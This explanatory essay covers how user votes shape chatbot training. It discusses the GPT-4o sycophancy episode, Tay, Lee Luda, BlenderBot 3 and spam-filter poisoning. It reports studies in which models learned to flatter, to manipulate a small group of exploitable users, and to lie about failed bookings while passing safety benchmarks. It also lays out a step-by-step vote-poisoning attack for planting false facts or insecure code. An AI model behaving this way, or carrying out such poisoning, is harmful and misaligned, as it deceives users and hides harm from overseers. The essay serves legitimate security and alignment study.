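On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI, it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, staff had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce this behavior. The next day they began restoring the previous version.

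OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer explanation on May 2, it said the update had combined several changes, including the new reward based on votes, changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

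An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on votes gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the weight on votes and 1 − *w* the weight on the primary reward, the honest answer leads by

0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.4*w* = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

With a weight of 0.2 on votes, the honest answer scores 0.08 higher than the flattering one. With a weight of 0.4, it scores 0.04 lower, so training favors flattery even though the primary reward still scores honesty higher by the same margin as before. The two answers tie at a weight of one third. Two changes that each raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would bring it to 0.4.

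OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes may have contributed, that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. It reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the votes. The case is good evidence that a large company released a model to hundreds of millions of people after adding such a reward, and that the model flattered them, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery the votes caused.

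The checks before release also failed. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, mainly because of its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check because it also counted users' votes, which the model had just been trained to earn.

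OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, it had said it would revise its use of feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but it did not promise in either statement to stop training on votes.

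### Do people rate agreement more highly?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, and several experiments support this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports one study with hypothetical conversations and another with live ones. In both, participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

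In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third or so expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A company could easily mistake votes for that chatbot for evidence of good advice, when they reflected a pleasant conversation.

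*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), the most detailed comparison, found a more complicated pattern. Naveed and Fain used system prompts to create four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and an ordinary version with no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed political questions such as a ban on single-use plastics. In another, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written. Each participant talked to only one version.

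People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each study had about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a small difference, but they would probably have detected a strong preference for extra flattery.

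The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, siding with the user 72% of the time on a benchmark about research opinions, against 55% for the accurate version. Naveed and Fain also tested how often each version answered factual questions correctly while a simulated user pressed for another answer. The accurate version scored 82%, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. The participants' ratings did not reflect the gap between the ordinary and the most sycophantic version, but they were discussing opinions and emails, so they may never have encountered the kind of factual error that the second test measured.

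These results suggest that votes would more reliably discourage a model from disagreeing than encourage it to flatter more and more. Votes would also do little to stop a model that had begun to flatter for another reason. None of these experiments involved training a model on the ratings, so they can't show how large the effect would be.

### How a model can learn to manipulate a few users

People differ in how readily they reward bad advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if a model can tell these people apart. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The researchers then used KTO to update the model's weights and began the next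 round with the updated model, as a company would if it trained repeatedly on live feedback.

The researchers built four environments:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a temptation, for example to take drugs again, and rewards the chatbot for supporting it.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to vote down a chatbot that admits it.
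- In *action-advice*, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they try it, they have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In *political-questions*, a user reveals a political opinion and rewards agreement.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated most of the users, but GPT-4o-mini simulated those in action-advice because the smaller model was not realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the starting situations for the conversations.

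The chatbot learned harmful behavior in all four environments within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, violence and theft, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of smoking, and agreed with extreme political views. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this kind of training.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy-talk because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward good advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. Each user's description hinted at their character, such as whether they were independent or easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone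 else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

One might expect the votes of the 98% to prevent this. Suppose ordinary users press thumbs-up for good advice 70% of the time and for harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while exploitable users do so 50% and 90% of the time. These numbers are made up, but the proportion of users is the one in the experiment. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice has an average approval rate of

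0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 69.6%.

If it encouraged everyone, its approval would collapse to 11.6%. But if it can recognize the exploitable users and encourages only them, it reaches

0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 70.4%.

Ordinary users' votes affect only how the chatbot behaves with people like them. A company that looked at average approval would see it rise by less than a percentage point and might take this as a small improvement.

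Standard tests could also miss the change. Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Even models trained only with exploitable users often scored no worse than before, and when 2% of the users in therapy-talk were exploitable, there was no difference. The benchmarks did not include the kinds of users and situations that triggered the harmful answers.

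To prevent the problem, the researchers mixed general safety examples into the training, at up to 75% of the data. This hardly reduced the harmful behavior in therapy-talk, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. A plausible reason is that the safety examples resembled the benchmarks more than they resembled a conversation with an exploitable user.

They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and discard the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in booking-assistance it changed the form of the deception. The judge removed conversations in which the chatbot lied about a booking, so the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking after the tool had failed, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This avoided angering users, and the judge often failed to recognize it as harmful.

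In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot still became harmful, because it learned from borderline cases that the judge had let through and then went further in the same direction. Using the rejected conversations as negative examples, instead of discarding them, did not reliably solve the problem. Reasoning before each answer did not protect the user either. When the researchers gave a trained model a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's good.

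### How far do results with simulated users carry over?

Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to reward certain harmful behavior, so their experiments show how such votes can affect a model through training, but not how often real people cast them. They concede that the action-advice setup is unrealistic. They did not use real users because repeatedly deploying a model that might encourage drug use would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real people vote this way.

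There is some evidence that such people exist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often in conversations with these signs than in ordinary ones. In some of them, users repeatedly asked for reassurance, and the chatbot agreed over dozens of messages that they were being stalked or had a divine mission. A model could learn to recognize such requests, much as the model in the experiment recognized hints about its users' character.

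Ratings for some kinds of conversation fell well below normal once the harm had occurred. Users who had sent a message that Claude drafted sometimes regretted it immediately and said it did not sound like them. But most of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy kept believing it. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction suggests waiting for people's later reactions. This might correct bad advice about a text message, but it would do less for a user whose false belief persists.

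Real feedback is also much less clear than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, explained what was wrong, and was specific enough to act on. In a benchmark with simulated users, 97.0% of tasks came with feedback that met all the criteria, against 50.4% in conversations with real people. The difference was nearly as large when they compared similar tasks. A model would therefore probably take longer to learn both manipulative strategies and useful behavior from real votes than from simulated ones.

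The choice of simulated user can also affect the result. An early version of Kongsilp's judge worked fairly well with simulated customers who reacted plainly to success or failure. The next version failed with more realistic customers, who thanked the model for trying even when it failed. Kongsilp changed the judge and the customers at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but thanking the model after failures clearly caused damage that tests with the plainer customers could not have revealed.

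The evidence from real users is strongest for a general drift toward pleasing people. Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot more cheerful and less helpful, and user votes probably contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which training on human evaluators' judgements led models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. These models usually knew nothing about the individual evaluator, whereas a deployed chatbot has the user's messages and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. But OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions no test of whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, and a company that looks only at averages would be unlikely to notice such a difference.

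Security researchers call a hidden behavior that appears only in response to certain cues a *backdoor*, and usually assume that an attacker planted it. In these experiments, votes from a small group of simulated users created one without any attacker. Williams and colleagues point out that real users could create one by accident or on purpose, and that the resulting models might be indistinguishable.

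## Which deployed chatbots have groups of users steered?

Groups of people have tried to make public chatbots misbehave, but it is much less clear whether any group has changed what a chatbot tells everyone else. The best-known cases are Microsoft's Tay, Scatter Lab's Lee Luda and Meta's BlenderBot 3, which all produced offensive remarks within days or weeks of their release. For each case, we need to know what users did, whether they acted together, whether and how the system changed, and how good the evidence is. Spam filters, which also learn from users' judgements, provide clearer evidence of organized campaigns.

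### Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the language of a 19-year-old American girl and replied in public to people who wrote to it. Tay was supposed to learn more about language as it chatted with more people, according to Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a similar promise from Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

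Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized two days after the launch. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

Many of Tay's offensive tweets came from users writing "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, which Tay then tweeted. This requires no learning, because the sentence is already in the conversation. In a private chat, only the user would have seen the result, but Tay's replies were public, so anyone who saw a screenshot could mistake the sentence for Tay's own.

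Some tweets need another explanation. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". Tay may have picked this up from other users that day, or from the text Microsoft trained it on before the launch. It may not even have had a stored claim about the Holocaust, since "it was made up" is a fluent reply to almost any question about whether something happened.

Contemporary reports mostly assumed that Tay had learned from its attackers. The BBC's *Tay*, for example, attributed the chatbot's views to nurture rather than nature. PC World was more careful, noting that Lee had not explained how the attack worked and reporting only as a common belief that Tay added the phrases it repeated to its vocabulary. If that belief is correct, Tay may have stored users' sentences and reused them in replies to other people. Microsoft could have emptied such a shared memory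 without any retraining. If Microsoft's software was instead adjusting Tay's weights during the day, the attack was feedback poisoning in the full sense. Microsoft's apology is compatible with both explanations, and leaves unclear whether "repeat after me" was a built-in function or something Tay had learned.

Tay's tweets changed during the day, but that isn't proof of learning either, because more users may have discovered the trick. Microsoft had also prepared fixed answers on some sensitive subjects, and when Tay began sending almost identical replies in favor of gender equality, observers suspected that staff were intervening. To separate these causes, someone would have had to ask Tay the same neutral questions before and after the attack, from accounts that had never mentioned the subject. Nobody outside Microsoft could do this once Tay was offline, and the company had already started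 deleting the offensive tweets.

The claim that users coordinated also rests largely on Microsoft's word. It is plausible, because news reports describe users of an anonymous message board who set out to make Tay say racist things. But Microsoft did not say how many accounts took part or how it knew they were working together. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had reportedly held over 40 million conversations since late 2014 without a major incident, which is some indirect evidence that Tay's users were to blame. The two services differed in language and platform, though, and perhaps in how strictly Microsoft moderated them.

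A week after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft put it back online by mistake during a test. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then sent the same sentence several times a second. It might have retained something from its first day, but it might equally have behaved this way without any attack. Tay is good evidence that a hostile crowd can make a public chatbot produce abuse within hours, but it remains unknown whether the crowd changed Tay for other users.

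### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. Luda was presented as a 20-year-old female student and attracted more than 750,000 users within weeks, according to an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post.

Some of these users organized abuse. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reports that people on several online message boards posted advice on how to make Luda "a sex slave", with screenshots of their own conversations. Scatter Lab had blocked certain keywords, but its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, admitted that a keyword filter could not prevent every inappropriate conversation. The people posting were cooperating, at least loosely, because they shared methods that others could copy. Those methods were closer to a jailbreak than to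 feedback poisoning, since nothing in the posts required Luda to change for anyone else.

Luda also made hateful remarks about minorities. When a user mentioned lesbians, it replied that it hated them and found them disgusting. Many people thought these remarks were connected to the organized abuse. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, users trained Luda to produce hate speech through a personalization feature.

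Kim rejected the comparison with Tay, saying that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations and that the company would introduce appropriate training signals gradually. The company planned to use the hostile messages as training material and apply the first results in the first quarter of 2021. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January, 20 days after launch, so there was very little time for any such training to affect Luda.

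Scatter Lab traced the hateful language to the data it had trained Luda on before the launch, about 10 billion messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app. It had obtained them through another of its products, Science of Love, to which people submitted their chats to find out whether the other person had romantic feelings for them. The company admitted that it had not removed all the offensive and sexual language from the messages.

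This explanation is more convincing than the claim that users trained Luda. Luda also revealed people's names, nicknames and home addresses. Private chats contain such details, and strangers on a message board would have had no reason to teach them to Luda, so text from the logs was clearly reaching its answers. Scatter Lab also had little to gain from blaming its own data, which drew attention to how it had collected the chats. South Korea's privacy regulator later ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, or about $92,900, according to Verdict. The allegations concerned 9.4 billion conversations from 600,000 people, some of them children under 14.

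Personalization may still have played a part. If Luda adapted to each user, someone could have encouraged it to be hateful and then published the conversation. Only that person's account would have been affected, but a screenshot wouldn't show that. The question will probably stay unresolved because Scatter Lab, for good reasons, promised to destroy the evidence. The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021) reports that the company decided to discard both the database and the trained algorithms.

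The users who shaped Luda most were probably customers of a different app. They had written messages to their partners and friends, often years earlier, and did not know that a chatbot would learn from them.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on August 5, 2022. It planned to improve the model using conversations with ordinary people, who bring up different subjects from paid testers. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate", and the chatbot sometimes asked what it could have done better.

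The first embarrassing screenshots appeared within days. Fortune (2022) describes one in which the chatbot seemed to write that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". The chatbot also wrote that it was a Christian. Information Age reports that it wrote that Donald Trump was still president.

The public had not taught BlenderBot 3 these things, though people could easily conclude that it had, since Meta had presented it as a chatbot that continually learns. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the technical report on the system, explains in a footnote to the word "continually" in its title that training takes place in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". In a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) on August 8, Joelle Pineau, who led fundamental AI research at Meta, wrote that the company had collected 70,000 conversations,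 which it "will use" to improve the chatbot. The screenshots were circulating before that training took place.

BlenderBot 3's long-term memory held notes about the person in the conversation, for instance that they had a black cat. The remarks more likely came from the model's original training text, which included a large collection of Reddit discussions, or from web pages it retrieved while answering. Shuster and colleagues found that the model often copied from search results and sometimes reproduced outdated information. An old page or old training text could explain the mistake about Trump. Users also provoked some of the remarks, although Meta had made them agree not to do so on purpose.

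Meta then did what it had announced, and its published results make BlenderBot 3 by far the best documented of the three chatbots. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they describe as relatively arbitrary. By this measure, about 30% of participants had adversarial or toxic conversations. Paid reviewers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the others. Hostile users therefore got worse answers than other people, even though the model's weights were the same for everyone.

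Such people might also vote maliciously. The table shows how often the reviewers rated the chatbot's messages as good for each type of user reaction.

| User's reaction to the message | Rated good, standard conversations | Rated good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No vote | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 44.0% | 50.0% |

In both groups, the reviewers approved of liked messages more often than messages without a vote, and they approved of messages reported as inappropriate much less often. Votes in adversarial conversations were less reliable but still tended to agree with the reviewers' judgments. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly, so a company can't identify feedback poisoning just by looking for rude users. A careful attacker would also have no reason to be rude.

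Xu and colleagues used the data to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. They combined users' votes with about 23,000 judgements from paid reviewers and several existing safety datasets, and tried a method for removing users whose votes looked untrustworthy. In conversations with human evaluators, 94.4% of the new version's responses were good, up from 85.3%. So a company could improve a chatbot using feedback from a public that included many hostile people, provided it did not simply trust that feedback.

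Their tests on a smaller version of the model also show that the training method matters. Training it to imitate what users had written lowered its score from 82.9% to 79.0%, while training it directly on users' votes about the chatbot's own messages raised the score to 85.1%. Using a reward model that also drew on the reviewers' judgements raised it to 90.4%. That same reward model produced the scores, which probably inflates the last result, but there is no obvious reason it would score imitation unfairly low. Imitation also gives an attacker direct control over the text the chatbot learns, which votes alone do not.

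None of this shows that a group of users steered BlenderBot 3. The classification is based on what people wrote, so it can't show whether any of them worked together. The model also improved, according to the published results.

### Spam filters

Email providers have dealt with organized false feedback for much longer than chatbot companies have. A spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". Spammers can open accounts, send spam to them, and mark it as "not spam".

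For example, a simple spam filter might judge a phrase by past reports. If users have marked 900 messages containing the phrase as spam and 100 as legitimate, the filter estimates a 90% chance (900/1,000) that the next such message is spam. If a spammer then uses 800 accounts to report one message each as legitimate, the estimate falls to 50% (900/1,800). The filter may start letting these messages through, so other users get more spam even though their own reports haven't changed.

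Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

The Gmail evidence is strong on the points where the chatbot cases are weak. Bursztein had access to the system, the attackers' method is clear, they had an obvious commercial motive, and Google was using the feedback to train a model for everyone. But Bursztein calls the campaigns attempts, and does not say that any of them let more spam through or how many accounts or false reports they involved. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so false reports would have had less influence than in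 the simple example.

Bursztein also describes people who use feedback to harm others. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app by giving it thousands of one-star ratings. He found a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. He concluded that developers should expect attackers to exploit any feedback mechanism. The CNN campaign shows that people will organize to cast false votes even without a financial motive, though it targeted an app's ranking rather than a language model.

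In a 2008 experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. They also found ways to stop a victim from receiving particular emails. A filter for one person or office may learn from a few thousand messages, so 1% might be a few dozen. For a service the size of Gmail, 1% would be an enormous number, and the provider would be much more likely to notice.

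Spammers write the messages they vote on, whereas someone trying to poison a chatbot has to work with the responses it generates, which should make poisoning harder. However, Google can usually determine whether a message is spam. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot was right to recommend one hotel over another, so false votes about such answers would be harder to recognize.

### Is there a confirmed case for a large language model?

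As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which coordinated votes changed the weights of a deployed large language model. The closest disclosed incident is OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but OpenAI attributed the model's flattery partly to ordinary users' votes and did not report an organized group. People have also manipulated the web pages that chatbots such as xAI's Grok retrieve, but this does not change the weights. Hillel and colleagues changed a model through prompts and votes, but in their own experiment.

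How much should this silence reassure us? Let *p* be the probability, before we consider the silence, that such an attack has succeeded somewhere. Let *d* be the probability that the public would have heard about it if it had. If false reports are negligible, the probability after hearing nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose *p* is 30%. The absence of reports lowers that probability to about 4% if the public would hear of nine in ten successful attacks, but only to about 28% if it would hear of one in ten. The 30% is arbitrary, so the conclusion depends mainly on *d*, the chance that the public would hear of a successful attack.

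*d* is probably low. Only the company can see both the votes and the training process, and it has little commercial reason to announce that strangers changed its product. The company may not even know about the attack, since the log does not record why anyone voted and a release gate is unlikely to test how the chatbot describes one product or person.

The known cases also came to light in ways that a quiet attack would not. Tay and BlenderBot 3 made shocking statements in public, and users shared screenshots of Luda's, so journalists could report on them without access to a training log. A travel assistant that had become slightly more likely to recommend one airline would produce no such screenshots. Even the Gmail campaigns became public only because someone at Google chose to describe them, months later and without numbers.

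Still, these attacks may really be rare. Attackers usually can't tell whether a company trains on their votes, and may wait months to see any effect. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a product can often do it more easily and quickly by publishing a web page that the chatbot will find.

The lack of public reports is also better evidence about some attackers than about others. People who attack chatbots for amusement need to recruit others and like to show off the results, as they did with Luda. If they had run a large campaign to corrupt ChatGPT through its thumbs buttons, they would probably have posted instructions and boasts on public message boards. A company promoting its products or a government spreading a political claim could use fake accounts instead of volunteers, and would have good reason to keep quiet if it worked.

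## How can prompts and votes alone change a model for everyone?

Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM found that a few hundred votes could lead a small model to pick a false statement over a true one, though the false facts mostly disappeared when the model answered in its own words. Teaching a chatbot a false fact with the thumbs buttons had seemed unlikely to work, because users can't write the answers they vote on and each person's votes are a tiny part of the total. Many researchers had also assumed that preference tuning mainly changes a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse, not its knowledge. Hillel's team tested these assumptions with wags, false financial news and insecure code.

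### Getting the model to write the false answer

If someone asks an ordinary chatbot what a wag is, it will hardly ever reply that it is a jungle animal, so there is no false answer to vote for. The attacker could order the chatbot to say so, much as people did with Tay, and it would probably obey every time. But then the vote would achieve almost nothing, because training can't make an answer more likely if the model is already certain to give it. The attack aims for something in between:

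1. The attacker supplies two statements, one saying that the wag is a jungle animal and one saying that no such animal exists, and gets the model to pick between them at random.
2. The attacker gives the false statement a thumbs-up when it appears, and the true one a thumbs-down.
3. The company trains the model on these votes together with everyone else's feedback.
4. Training makes the false statement more likely, and some of that change carries over to conversations in which another user simply asks what a wag is.

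The researchers first checked that models would produce both statements. Zephyr, the model they used most, wrote the false one in 68% of its responses, and Qwen 2.5 did so in 47%. Both are open models with about 7 billion parameters, or weights. GPT-5, a much more capable OpenAI model from 2025, wrote it in 43% of 150 responses. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on any votes, so its result covers only this first step. More capable models are unlikely to be better protected at this step, because a model that follows instructions well will make the random choice as asked.

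The last step is doubtful because a model might learn to favor the false statement only when asked to choose at random. In one version of the attack, the researchers therefore ended the attacker's prompt with the ordinary question "What is a wag?" so that the model would associate the false answer with the question itself.

### How a vote changes the weights

For most of their experiments, Hillel and colleagues used KTO, the method that needs only likes and dislikes. Its *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, is

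*L*_KTO = average of [ 1 − σ( *f* β [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀(*x*) ] ) ].

The average runs over all the examples in the training data. As before, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, and *r* is the logarithm of the new model's probability of giving that response divided by the old copy's. The other symbols have these meanings:

- *f* is the vote, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
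- *z*₀(*x*) is the baseline, the average of *r* over the responses that the new model would give to the same prompt.
- β sets how sharply the loss reacts to a change in *r*. The researchers used 0.1.
- σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Before training, the new model and the old copy are identical, so *r* and *z*₀ are both 0 and every example has a loss of 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of a liked answer about wags. Its *r* rises to 0.69 and, if we ignore the baseline, its loss falls to about 0.483. Doubling the probability of a disliked answer would raise its loss to about 0.517. Training lowers the loss, so it makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely.

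To see why an even split helps the attacker, we need the size of the change that one example causes. If we treat the baseline as fixed during a training step, the change in the weights is proportional to

*f* β σ(*u*) [1 − σ(*u*)] × gradient of log π(*y* | *x*),

where *u* is the expression inside σ in the loss. At the start *u* is 0, so everything before the gradient equals β/4 for every liked answer, whatever the prompt. Any difference between prompts must come from the gradient.

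Let *p* be the probability that the model writes the false statement when it receives the attacker's prompt, and suppose that it otherwise writes the true one. In this simplified case, the gradient for the false statement is proportional to 1 − *p*. If the model is certain to write it, *p* is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the vote teaches the model nothing. If *p* is 0, the false statement never appears and the attacker never gets to reward it. Since the attacker can reward it only in a fraction *p* of conversations, the average effect per conversation is proportional to

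*p*(1 − *p*).

This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At 1% or 99% it is only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. A thumbs-down for the true statement adds the same amount again, so it doesn't change the best value of *p*. A patient attacker can still use a rare answer, because a single vote for it has a strong effect, but at 1% the attacker would need about 100 conversations to see it once.

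*r* starts at exactly zero for every response, because the two copies of the model are still the same. The choice of prompts therefore can't affect its starting value, although Hillel and colleagues attribute the strength of their attack partly to choosing prompts for which *r* starts near zero. An even split helps because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* = 1/2.

The researchers also tested DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. Its loss is

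*L*_DPO = −average of log σ( β [ *r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l) ] ),

where *y*_w is the preferred answer and *y*_l the rejected one. The attacker's prompt can supply such a pair, since the model will write both statements if it gets the prompt often enough. This loss depends only on the difference between the two values of *r*. It can fall because the false answer has become more likely, or simply because the true one has become less likely. A model trained this way may therefore favor the false statement in a direct comparison and still hardly ever write it.

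### Results on two-choice questions

Each main experiment used 2,000 training examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The researchers used a program to assemble the attacker's votes and trained the model for less than an hour on one graphics processor. They then tested it without the attacker's instructions. The table shows how often the model chose or wrote the false claim or the insecure code.

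| Attack | Two-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wags, random choice | 51% (5% before) | No effect |
| Wags, random choice plus ordinary question | 65% (5% before) | No effect |
| Wags, researchers write the whole example | 97% (5% before) | 93% |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Wags, trained with DPO | About 11% | 5% |

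In one two-choice question, the options were that wags live in the jungles of Africa and often dance in the rain, or that the wag is not a real animal. Guessing would give the false option half the time, so the 51% shows that the model had stopped favoring the truth, but not that it believed wags exist. Adding the ordinary question to the attacker's prompt raised the figure to 65%, which is better evidence of a false belief.

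When the researchers gave themselves full control of the training data, they paired the plain question directly with the false answer and labeled it as liked. The model then chose the false statement 97% of the time, so preference tuning can change what a model presents as fact. An attacker who can only vote is less successful because the model learns the false answer in an artificial situation, and what it learns only partly carries over to the plain question.

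The false financial news consisted of plausible headlines about well-known companies and the economy. The model chose these 34% of the time before the attack, probably because small models often guess at such questions. For the insecure code, the researchers rewarded programs that skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website. This attack worked just as well in open-ended answers, where 60% of the model's programs skipped the check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

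The attacks did not noticeably damage the model's general ability. On a short exam covering many school and university subjects, it scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the full-control attack. It also scored around 60% after the attacks that used only prompts and votes. A release check based only on general exams would have passed all these models.

### Do honest votes dilute the attack?

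Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback in the experiment with false financial news. The effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned examples. When they mixed these 100 with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false headlines 73% of the time, compared with 80.7% when 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned. The attack lost little strength when the *poisoned share*, the fraction of training examples that are malicious, fell from 10% to about 1%.

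The researchers conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the *poisoned count*, the absolute number of malicious examples. They think this is because the poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, so their effects add up. A vote on a recipe or a math answer pushes the weights in an unrelated direction, so it does little to cancel those effects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training.

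This explanation assumes that few honest users vote on the same subject as the attacker. That is realistic for an obscure animal, and perhaps for a small company or a little-known person. It is less realistic for the stock market, where many people would ask the same questions and some would oppose the attacker by voting down wrong answers. Hillel and colleagues did not test the attack against opposing votes.

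Other research on poisoned preferences is more mixed. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models and found that an attack's effect grew with the poisoned share of the data. When the dataset size is fixed, share and count rise together, so such a result can't show which one matters. *PoisonBench* also found that larger models were not inherently more resistant, so Zephyr's small size is not by itself a reason to dismiss Hillel's results. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis showing that an attacker may need to add many poisoned preferences to mislead a model trained on a fixed dataset.

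### Why the false facts mostly failed to appear in ordinary answers

People usually ask a chatbot open questions and rarely ask it to choose between two statements. When Hillel and colleagues asked the trained models open questions about wags or the financial news, the models answered as they would have before the attack. This happened with datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, of which 10%, 30% or 40% were poisoned. The datasets contained up to 2,000 poisoned examples, ten times as many as in the main experiment.

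The false claims appeared only in a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and in just 16% of the answers. The researchers expect that more poisoned feedback would eventually close the gap, but one preliminary result can't show how much more an attacker would need. An attacker who had to supply half of all the feedback would also be unlikely to influence a popular chatbot.

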